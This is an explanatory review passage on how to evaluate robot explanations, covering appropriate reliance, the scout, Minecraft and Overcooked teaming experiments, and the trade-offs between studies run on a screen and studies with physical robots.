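Researchers often ignore such limits when they word their conclusions. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) criticises claims such as "human users tend to favor explanations about policy rather than about single actions". It proposes writing "tended" instead, which limits the claim to the people in the study. This small change would keep researchers from presenting a result about Ms. Pac-Man players as a fact about people who live with robots.

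### When self-reports are the right measure

Self-report is the natural measure of how people feel about a robot. The owner of the kitchen arm may predict its movements well and still be uneasy when it moves behind her. Asking her is also the natural way to learn whether an explanation annoys her or whether she wants the robot in her home at all. When Sheidlower and colleagues set up their soup-stacking arm in a university lobby, they asked people how they would decide whether a robot was good enough at a task to want one, a question that a prediction test could not have answered.

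Researchers go wrong when they use an answer to one question as evidence for another. People's comfort with the arm isn't evidence that it is safe, and their rating an explanation as useful isn't evidence that it improved their predictions. Sheidlower and colleagues' online participants, for example, called failure descriptions useful, although the descriptions hadn't significantly improved their predictions. The descriptions could still be worth providing, because people may want to know what might break even if that doesn't help them predict whether something will.

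The questionnaire also has to suit the people answering it. Gyevnar and Towers warn that ratings can depend on how a question is phrased and who answers it. Silva and colleagues note that a well-known scale for satisfaction with explanations was not designed for untrained people. Madumal and colleagues had used that scale with Mechanical Turk workers, so their results on satisfaction are less secure than their results on prediction.

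Confidence ratings are most useful alongside an objective measure. Gyevnar and Towers recommend checking whether users' beliefs match how well the explanation works, because an explanation that gives people strong but false beliefs can leave them worse off than no explanation. For example, someone who is wrongly certain that the arm will wait may reach across the counter, when she would probably have kept her hands away if she hadn't known what it would do.

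## Testing whether explanations improve reliance and joint work

A person can understand the kitchen arm and still use it badly. Its owner might know that it usually fails with the bottle of tea but let it carry the bottle anyway because she is in a hurry. Her son might know nothing about the policy and still do well by taking the can whenever a light comes on. Tests of understanding miss both cases, so researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps people use a robot have to measure *appropriate reliance*: following the robot when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can fail through *misuse*, relying on a robot that is wrong, or *disuse*, ignoring one that is right.

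### More trust without better judgement

Suppose a robot declares each of 100 buildings safe or dangerous and is right about 80 of them. Its user follows 70% of its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong, so she follows 56 right ones and 14 wrong ones. An engineer then adds an explanation that makes the robot sound more convincing, and the user follows 90% of both kinds, or 72 right and 18 wrong. She would probably say she trusts the robot more. But she is no better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and she now catches two of its 20 mistakes instead of six.

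Her decisions still improve, from 62 correct to 74, simply because the robot is usually right. (Following it every time would give her 80.) A rise in correct decisions therefore doesn't prove that an explanation helped someone judge the robot. She avoids 16 needless overrides but accepts four more of the robot's mistakes, which leaves her worse off if accepting a wrong verdict does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

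When there are only two options, two equations describe her behaviour:

compliance = r·h + (1 − r)·f

correct decisions = r·h + (1 − r)·(1 − f)

Here r is the share of verdicts that are right, h is how often she follows the right ones, and f is how often she follows the wrong ones. A useful explanation widens the gap between h and f. If h were 90% and f were 30%, she would make 86 correct decisions, more than the robot gets right by itself.

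### Searching buildings with a robot scout

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, ran an experiment much like this example. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied the kitchen robot and the dishwasher.) People recruited online searched eight buildings in a simulated town three times, with a robot that scanned each building first. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without protective gear died in the simulation, and the mission restarted. Putting the gear on took 30 seconds, and so did taking it off.

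One version of the robot was always right, and the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some participants received only the robot's verdict, while others also received its confidence, such as 78%, or the readings from its weapon sensor, camera and microphone. With the perfect robot, explanations did not significantly change any reported measure. With the faulty one, the share of successful missions rose from 52% without explanations to 94% with sensor readings and 97% with confidence figures.

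In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) gave a similar task to 61 students at an American military school. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. It stated its confidence in half of the missions and gave only its verdict in the other half.

Neither paper gives separate rates for how often people followed right and wrong verdicts, but the two equations give approximate ones. The 2016 calculation covers only the faulty robot and uses the paper's error rate of 16.7%.

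| Experiment and message | Compliance | Correct decisions | Right verdicts followed (calculated) | Wrong verdicts followed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, verdict only | 74.2% | 71.9% | 78% | 57% |
| 2016, with sensor readings | 81.5% | 87.0% | 91% | 34% |
| 2016, with confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% | 96% | 28% |
| 2018, verdict only | 89.3% | 69% | 86% | about 100% |
| 2018, with confidence | 78.9% | 85.1% | 90% | 35% |

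In both experiments, people who received explanations followed right verdicts more often and wrong ones much less often. Compliance alone would not have shown this, because it rose in 2016 (though not significantly) and fell in 2018. Without explanations, the students seem to have accepted nearly every wrong verdict but not every right one, possibly because a false "safe" required no action, whereas a true warning meant stopping to put on the gear.

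Wang and colleagues also point out that compliance in 2018 ended up close to the robot's 80% accuracy. This is weak evidence, because someone who followed a random 80% of the verdicts would match it too, yet be right only 68% of the time. The 85.1% of correct decisions is more convincing, because students who always obeyed the robot would have been right only 80% of the time.

The 2016 results are less reliable. Each fatal mistake sent people back to buildings they had already searched, so the calculated rates are rough. The comparison between groups is also a problem. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a longer account of what appears to be largely the same data, shows that the people who received confidence figures or all three sensor readings took part in a later round than those who received only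 verdicts. The 18 people with incomplete data all came from groups with explanations, and if they were the ones who struggled, leaving them out makes the explanations look better than they were. The 2018 students each worked with every version of the robot, in varying order, so their results don't depend on comparing rounds.

### True explanations that don't help

The longer account covers 202 people and includes an explanation that failed. In the first round, the robot reported only the readings from its weapon sensor and camera. People who received these reports felt they understood the robot better. But with the faulty robot, they made 74.0% of their decisions correctly, hardly more than the 71.9% for people who received only verdicts.

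The reports were accurate, but a broken camera shows no gunmen even when some are present. Adding the microphone helped because it could pick up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera had found nothing. The confidence figure helped in a similar way, by falling when the sensors disagreed. By contrast, the explanations in the quiz study by Silva and colleagues supported wrong answers as well as right ones.

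People didn't need to understand the scout to rely on it well. After each mission in 2018, the students named the parts of the robot that needed repair. They scored 41% after missions with verdicts only and 28% after missions with confidence figures, even though they rated their understanding higher with the confidence figures (3.65 out of 7, compared with 2.75). Wang and colleagues suggest that students without explanations had to work out what was wrong with the robot, while the others could go by its stated confidence. Going by the confidence is enough for a teammate who has to enter the next building, but not for someone who has to repair the camera.

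### From planning models to learned policies

Each of these scouts planned with a *partially observable Markov decision process* rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. This explicit model includes the chance that a sensor will miss something. Each robot calculated the probability of danger to choose its verdict, so it already had a confidence figure to report.

A learned policy may have no such figure. The chance of success that Cruz and colleagues calculate from a Q-value depends partly on how far away the reward is, so it could stay high while the robot makes a mistake. The uncertainty signal in LM-X is more promising. In either case, an engineer would have to check that the number falls when the robot is wrong, because the benefit to the scout's teammates depended on that.

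Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, moved from planners to reinforcement learning and studied how decision-tree explanations affect transparency. The team's 2016 experiments measured transparency by having participants rate their own understanding, and higher ratings would not establish whether they relied on the robot appropriately. Unlike a confidence figure, a decision tree can show that the robot declared a building safe because the camera found nothing, but the user still has to know that the camera is unreliable.

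### Building a house together

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied a broader form of teamwork than accepting or rejecting verdicts, in which the partner does part of the work. In the video game Minecraft, a simulated robot gathered materials and crafted parts while a person built a house from 89 objects. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as a set of small decision trees. The screen showed no explanation, a short phrase about what the robot was doing, or the trees with the active branches highlighted.

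In the first study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation improved their answers about how the robot made decisions, but only the trees improved their predictions of what it would do, so the trees would have seemed better if the study had tested only comprehension.

In the second study, 30 people built the house with the robot. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrases than with no explanation or the trees. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the screen showed the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own policy.

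So the trees helped people predict the robot but helped neither group build faster. Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a fair idea of what a cooperative partner would do, so reading about it distracted them from building. This is plausible, but the groups were small, the researchers divided them after seeing the data, and the experts' slowdown only just reached statistical significance. Even the novices had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft.

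Finishing time is also a poor measure of how well two partners work together. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) includes a case study of earlier human-machine teams, in which high performance typically came from the machine acting independently. An explanation could raise such a team's score just by persuading the person to stay out of the way. Researchers can check for this by recording who did what and measuring what the robot achieves alone. The same paper presents tree-shaped policies trained by reinforcement learning, with a graphical interface that lets users change the robot's behaviour if they dislike its strategy, instead of overriding each move.

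### Cooking with a learned partner

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations of a partner with a learned policy in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game that researchers use as a benchmark for teamwork. The partner's "manager" layer chose one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and its "worker" layer made the individual moves. The explanation could state the subtask directly, so it needed no surrogate and was true when the partner gave it.

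But the manager made a new choice at every time step, and constant messages overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore limited the messages to moments when coordination mattered, such as when the person was blocking the partner's path, and left at least six seconds between messages. In the main experiment, 14 people received no explanations, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them spoken. Everyone played four sessions of 80 seconds.

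People without explanations averaged 125 points, while the other two groups together averaged 114. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Calculated from the published figures, the 95% interval for the effect of explanations runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for players like these, most of whom knew video games well. Detecting a difference this size would take about 60 people per group.

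Scores rose by 11.2 points per session with spoken explanations, 8.0 with written ones and 5.4 with none, but these differences were not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to a partner faster. However, the groups with explanations scored lower on average, so they may have improved more just because they started further behind. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions, which nobody in the audio group reported. Users can miss written explanations because they are watching the task.

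### Computer-science experience and a crash

The experts and novices in Minecraft differed in their skill at the task. Knowledge of computing matters too, according to Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They showed 231 online participants a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. The study aimed to inform explanations of reinforcement learning, but the car followed a decision tree from a set that people had specified, not a learned policy.

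Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats, all containing the same rules: the tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short computer program. Participants predicted the car's next few actions in four clips, first without the explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence each time. Each answer was worth between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on confidence, and wrong answers were subtracted from the total. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it. This method penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and those are the most likely to lead to misuse.

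The tree beat the simplified text by about 2.5 points on a scale from −8 to 8, and the program beat it by 1.4. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either, and one called the program "functionally useless". The more computer-science experience participants had, the better trees and programs did relative to simplified text in the prediction scores. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

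Before predicting the car's actions, participants had watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finishing line or crashed. Both videos used the same policy. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the car and its explanations, but they predicted its actions just as well and rated the explanations as no less useful or easy to use. The effect on trust was unclear because the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test. Participants never had to decide whether to take over from the car, so the study can't show whether seeing a crash makes people override a car that is driving well.

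### What people think of a robot that explains itself

Explanations can change people's impressions of a robot without making them better at working with it. In *Explain Yourself!* (2022), Ambsdorf and colleagues had two simulated robots play a competitive board game against each other, one explaining its moves and the other only announcing them. People found the explaining robot livelier and more human-like, but did not rate it as significantly more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. Liveliness might matter to a company selling a companion robot, but it should not influence a person's decision about whether to let the robot carry a hot pan.

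In the Minecraft study, both experts and novices rated the robot with visible trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, but the trees made neither group faster. A researcher using only the questionnaires would have recommended the trees to everyone. In Overcooked, by contrast, people who heard spoken explanations tended to find the partner less trustworthy (p = 0.10), possibly because it sometimes announced one subtask and then switched to another. If that result holds up, their lower trust reflected how the partner actually behaved.

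The trust ratings for the faulty scout are harder to interpret. In 2016 they rose from 4.31 out of 7 with verdicts only to 6.15 with confidence figures, almost as high as the 6.39 for the perfect robot without explanations. Wang and colleagues defend this much trust in a robot with a broken camera by arguing that the explanations made it more useful, and people's decisions support them. The same rating would be alarming if people had followed more of the robot's wrong verdicts, so studies need to report decisions alongside trust scores.

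Appearance and apologies had even less to do with decisions. After the first mission in 2018, students trusted a dog-like scout less than one that looked like a machine (3.58 compared with 4.39), but the difference disappeared from the second mission onwards. In some missions the robot admitted its mistakes and promised to update its algorithms, though the students never saw it do so. These apologies had no significant effect on trust overall or on the students' decisions.

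### When to leave the explanation out

An explanation is worth giving if it is likely to improve a decision enough to justify the attention it takes. When a robot is very reliable, there is little to improve. With the perfect scout, people followed 93.4% of verdicts when they received only the verdicts and 87.8% when they also received confidence figures. The difference was not significant, but seeing a confidence figure of 78% could easily lead someone to overrule a robot that is right. If the kitchen arm almost never dropped plastic boxes, and a dropped box did no harm, its owner would gain little from hearing the reasons for each movement.

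A skilled person may also be better off without explanations during a fast task, as the Minecraft experts seem to have been. She could turn them off and ask for reasons afterwards or when something goes wrong, though she would still need to know that the arm had stopped while holding a can.

The case for giving no explanation is strongest when the explanation would sound equally convincing whether the robot is right or wrong, and the robot's mistakes do serious harm. In the example of the 100 buildings, such an explanation led the user to miss four of the six mistakes she used to catch. An engineer should leave out the arm's stated confidence until she has tested whether it falls before the arm drops a glass.

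## Moving from screen studies to physical robots

The scouts, the Minecraft builder and the Overcooked cook all worked with people through a screen. Cruz and colleagues' crowd workers saw a real Nao robot, but only on video. The kitchen arm will move within reach of the owner's son, and an explanation that works on a screen may fail in the kitchen because he is busy, nervous or looking the other way. Testing every explanation beside a real arm would take months, so the engineer has to decide which results from screen studies she can apply to the arm.

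### What a screen leaves out

People who work with a simulated robot know that it can't hit them. Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) write in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* that they could not remove this difference when they built a browser version of a laboratory task. They thought people might keep further away from the real robot and therefore choose different objects to pick up. On a screen, the son won't be hurt if he wrongly guesses that the arm will wait, but at the counter he might stand back until the arm has finished, however well he understands it.

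A screen also fixes the viewpoint. In the browser task, the robot sometimes blocked part of the workspace, while people in the laboratory could lean to one side to see around it. But a fixed camera can also make the robot too easy to follow, because the researcher chooses an angle that shows the gripper and the can, whereas the son may have his back to both.

Timing also changes. In a pilot study, Hümmer and colleagues found that dragging objects with a mouse was faster than picking up real ones, so people in the browser would have done a larger share of the work. Explanations take time too. LM-X's alarm went off an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure, slightly less than the 1.6 seconds it takes to say a four-word warning at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute. Someone reading the same warning under a paused video has no time limit.

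Noise and the user's other tasks can also make a physical robot's explanations easy to miss. Several Overcooked players missed written messages even though the whole game was on one screen. In a kitchen, the user may have to hear the robot over a running tap or look away from a knife to read its message.

Laboratory studies with physical robots also leave out some failures that a household robot would have. Hümmer and colleagues used parts that compensated for the robot's inaccurate placement, and an experimenter entered each participant's moves by hand so that the robot didn't have to rely on a camera.

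### Does it matter whether the robot is in the room?

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reviewed experiments and found that people performed better with a robot in the same room than with one on video. People responded no differently to robots and animated characters when both appeared on a screen, so Li concluded that presence matters and having a body does not. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* cites a review in which 79% of 39 effects, drawn from 12 studies, favoured the robot in the room and 10% favoured the robot on video. These percentages don't show how large the effects were, and effects from the same study are not independent. The effects also include how positively people saw the robot, which matters less here than whether they understood it.

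Much of this research concerns robots that do no physical work. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviews 65 studies of robots that entertain, inform or assist people mainly through social interaction. Unlike an arm that puts away groceries, such a robot can often do its job from a screen.

Individual experiments often find no difference between meeting a robot in person and seeing it on a screen. Friebe and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a robot's gaze directed people's attention about as strongly on a screen as in the room. Having a body made a difference in their experiment but physical presence did not, which is the reverse of Li's conclusion. They note that their task involved no touch and little attention to spatial relations, and that presence may matter more in complex interactions.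 Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, found no significant difference in trust or engagement when people met a museum robot in person, in virtual reality or on a screen. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* reports that in earlier trials people gave similar judgments of the direction from which a robot approached them, whether live or on video, though the participants came only from universities.

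*A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* includes the comparison closest to a test of reliance. A robot coached adults looking for targets in radar images, giving them ambiguous feedback. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to their accuracy, their speed or how often they complied.

Other results changed when the robot was in the room. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or shown on video. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but were more likely to fulfil an unusual request when it was there in person. If that applies to kitchen robots, screen studies could underestimate misuse, because people might go along with a robot beside them when they would have overruled it on a screen.

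*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports a finding that did not transfer to a physical robot and that bears more directly on explanations. In a virtual experiment, the way researchers introduced a robot changed how much of a mind people thought it had. With a real robot, neither the introduction nor the robot's behaviour had that effect. There may still have been a small effect, which the paper estimates would take more than 200 people to detect. Still, an explanation partly introduces a robot, and on a screen it may be nearly all a participant has to go on.

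None of these experiments asked people to predict what a learned policy would do. They give some reason to expect that people can recognise a robot's direction or target as well on a screen as in person, but less reason to expect that their compliance with the robot and impressions of it will be the same in both settings.

### The same task in a browser and a laboratory

Hümmer and colleagues studied joint work in a shared space, which more closely resembles the kitchen setting. They had 29 people assemble structures from blocks with a robot arm, some at a laboratory workbench and the rest in a browser. Both groups saw the same pictures of the finished structure. A traffic light showed when they could take the next part, which kept the relative pace of person and robot the same in both versions.

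To compare how people worked, the researchers wrote each person's sequence of moves as a string of letters. They calculated the *Levenshtein distance* between strings, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, turning ABC into ACB takes two substitutions. Grouping similar strings revealed three strategies in the first task. Eleven people built the front part first, ten built the rear part first, and eight alternated.

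Every strategy appeared in both settings, and Hümmer and colleagues conclude that people's decisions were consistent. But seven of the 13 people in the laboratory began with the front, compared with four of the 16 in the browser. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 63 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a huge one. In the second task 26 of the 29 people used the same strategy, which left little to compare. (The counts for that task imply 15 people in the browser group instead of 16, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.)

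Questionnaires about safety, workload and blocked views showed no significant differences either. Discomfort with the way the robot moved came closest to significance (p = 0.070). The laboratory participants had been able to touch and move the robot beforehand, and 40% had worked with robots before, which may have made them less nervous than a typical family would be.

Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant difference between two settings does not show that the settings are the same. That requires an *equivalence test*, in which researchers first state the largest difference they would consider unimportant and then test whether the true difference is smaller. Hümmer and colleagues did not run one because they knew of no sound way to choose that limit for their measures.

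The choice is easier for predictions of a robot's next move. Suppose the engineer would accept a gap of up to 10 percentage points between screen and kitchen, and people are right about 70% of the time in both. To have an 80% chance of confirming this, she would need about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.10² ≈ 360

people in each setting, if each made one prediction. Hümmer and colleagues call their combined results strong evidence of consistency, which seems too generous for 29 people. Their robot also gave no explanations, and nobody had to work out what a learned policy would do. Their method of matching the viewpoint, task and pace would still be useful to anyone designing a screen study.

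### When a learning robot overrides its own choice

*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) studied explanations from a robot that was learning to reach a goal on a grid by updating Q-values. Each of the 26 participants placed the goal and the obstacles, then told the robot to pass obstacles clockwise or anticlockwise, or to keep to the north or the south. The procedure suggests a physical robot in the room, but the paper's text does not name the robot's model.

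The robot's choices pass through a *shield*, a program that can replace an action before the robot carries it out. The shield first lists the safe actions. If the robot has chosen an unsafe action, the shield picks a safe one at random. It then switches to the action the user would prefer if that action is safe and its Q-value is at least as high as the current choice's. If the final action differs from the robot's original choice, the robot gives a contrastive explanation in the form "the robot selected A because if it had selected B …".

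Suppose the user prefers north, and north, east and west are all safe, with invented Q-values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. If the robot is about to try east, the shield sends it north and the robot explains the change. If it is about to go west, the shield does nothing and the robot stays silent.

Under this rule, when the robot chooses the action with the highest Q-value, a preferred action can replace it only if the two are tied. Preferences therefore take effect mostly when the robot is experimenting, or early in training when many Q-values are still equal, a consequence that Angelopoulos and colleagues don't discuss. Once the robot has learned the task, explanations will be rare, and the few that appear will cover why the shield intervened rather than why the policy favours a particular route.

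Every participant experienced four versions of the robot in random order: plain learning, learning with explanations, learning that followed preferences, and learning with both. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood why the robot had moved as it did, how well they understood what it would do next, and how closely its behavior had matched their expectations. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined the three ratings into a transparency score.

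| Comparison of transparency scores | Higher score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both vs explanations only | Both | below 0.001 |
| Both vs plain learning | Both | 0.002 |
| Both vs preferences only | Both | 0.036 |
| Preferences only vs explanations only | Preferences only | 0.030 |
| Explanations only vs plain learning | No significant difference | – |
| Preferences only vs plain learning | No significant difference | – |

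The combination scored best, but explanations alone did not significantly improve on plain learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people felt ignored by a robot that explained itself after disregarding what they had asked for. Participants rated that version significantly less sociable than the other three. The explanation-only robot may also have given fewer explanations, since without preferences the shield presumably had only unsafe actions to replace.

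The paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. With six comparisons, a simple correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the first two rows meet it. The third row, which shows what explanations add for a robot that already follows preferences, is no longer significant. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the full system seemed clearer than plain learning, but weak evidence that the explanations contributed to this.

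These were all self-reports. Participants said how well they understood what the robot would do next, but never had to predict it.

### Teaching an arm by hand and on a screen

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people taught the Franka arm to carry a mug by guiding the arm with their hands. The arm was learning a reward from these demonstrations, not by trial and error. Before some demonstrations, participants heard which feature the robot was unsure of, such as its distance from a laptop. Before others, they watched the robot's current best attempt or received only a general request.

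The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well the motions favoured by the learned reward met the true objectives. Demonstrations given after an explanation raised the score by 0.021, while those in the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. However, the learning program gave special weight to the named feature only when the robot had explained what it was unsure of. When the researchers applied this weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the program how to interpret the demonstrations, which required information about what people had been asked to show.

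The demonstrations also showed that some people had misunderstood the explanation. When told that the robot was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some people showed it a reasonable working distance, but others kept the arm as far away as they could. Asking whether the explanation was clear might not have uncovered this, since both groups could honestly have answered yes. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and five people preferred the explanation while five preferred watching the robot's attempt.

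In a later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) moved the teaching to a screen. They showed 12 people pairs of simulated motions and asked which they preferred. They used simulation because running arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe without a filter, and a filter would have hidden the bad motions that people needed to reject. A robot that learns only from filtered examples can overvalue behaviour that people dislike.

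Explanations helped more clearly in this study. Naming the uncertain feature improved the learned reward, made the choices easier and reduced workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. As in the earlier study, the program interprets answers differently after an explanation, so part of the improvement may come from the program rather than from people's answers. Participants did not significantly prefer having explanations, and some disliked being told to concentrate on one feature.

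Choosing on a screen was also much less tiring. Participants rated its physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for the people who had guided the arm by hand. But the participants choosing on a screen had to judge the motions by objectives the researchers gave them, such as keeping the mug away from a person, so the study can't show how much distance they would have wanted if they had been that person.

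Merker and colleagues then ran the best motions on a real Franka arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, without participants. This exposed a flaw in one of their measures. The program measured closeness to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass near the stove's edge and still appear well clear of it. If an explanation used that number, the son could be told that the arm was keeping its distance while he watched it pass close to the stove.

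### The price of a physical test

Suppose the engineer expects an explanation to raise correct predictions of the kitchen arm's next move from 60% to 75%. The sample-size formula for comprehension studies gives about 149 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting this increase, if each person makes one prediction. Sessions in Angelopoulos and colleagues' study lasted 20 to 30 minutes. At half an hour each, sessions for roughly 300 people would occupy the arm for 150 hours, or five working weeks at six hours a day. A study on a screen would take none of the arm's time and could test many people at once.

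Payments to participants account for a smaller part of the difference. Hümmer and colleagues paid each person €10 in the laboratory and €5 in the simulation, which for 300 people would come to €3,000 and €1,500. In *Exploring Human-robot Interaction by Simulating Robots*, Kassem and Michahelles (2022) put the cost of buying and mounting a robot at thousands of euros. By contrast, a student on their team who had never used the simulation software learned to connect it to robot control in three weeks.

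Asking each person for eight predictions, as in the comprehension study, would cut each group to about 35 people. The 70 people would need 35 hours of robot time if eight predictions fit into half an hour. Having everyone try the arm both with and without explanations would reduce these numbers further, but anyone who learns in the first half that the arm waits for hands will still know it in the second.

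Groups of 12 are far too small for this purpose. If each participant makes one prediction, groups this small would probably not reveal even a rise from 60% to 90%. They can still reveal common problems. If one user in five fails to notice a warning light, the chance that at least one of 12 participants misses it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. For a problem that affects one user in 50, the chance is only 22%.

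### What to test where

Kassem and Michahelles suggest that predictability and transparency might matter equally for simulated and real robots, but that people can judge safety and trust better with a real one. This is an opinion from a short position paper, and Plomin and colleagues' result on trust doesn't support it. But it fits the differences between a screen and a kitchen reasonably well, and the engineer could divide her questions in a similar way.

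| Question about the kitchen arm | Where to test it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence help people predict the next move? | Screen | The answer depends mainly on information, and the test needs large groups |
| Which of several wordings do people misunderstand? | Screen, then a few people with the arm | A screen can compare many wordings, but actions may reveal other misreadings |
| Would people step in before the arm hits someone? | Screen or virtual reality | The real event is too dangerous to stage |
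| Does the son notice the message while he is cooking? | Arm | Noise, viewpoint and divided attention decide the answer |
| Does he keep his hand clear, or take the can in time? | Arm, moving slowly with a plastic can | Real timing and some sense of risk affect what he does |
| Is the owner comfortable with the arm behind her? | Arm | Her own comfort is the thing being measured |

The engineer should start with a screen study once the explanation has passed its fidelity checks. There she can drop weak wordings and test whether the best one beats a placebo. She can then make the study more like the kitchen by limiting the time to answer, playing kitchen noise and giving participants a second task. Kassem and Michahelles built a task like this, in which people solved arithmetic problems while supervising a simulated robot that sorted cubes. An explanation that fails under those conditions is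 unlikely to work at a real counter.

Next, about a dozen people would work beside the arm, each doing an ordinary job such as making a sandwich. The engineer would record whether they noticed each message, what they did and how long it took. This pilot would use about six hours of robot time. Only an explanation that passed the pilot would justify the 35-hour comparison with a group that receives no explanation. That comparison should score what people do as well as what they predict.

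Even then, participants can watch the arm in person only while it does something safe. After half an hour beside a slow arm handling plastic cans, they may trust it more than they should, a concern that also led Merker and colleagues to avoid filtered motions. The engineer could also show them recordings or simulations of the arm's worst failures, then check whether they still know when to keep their hands away.
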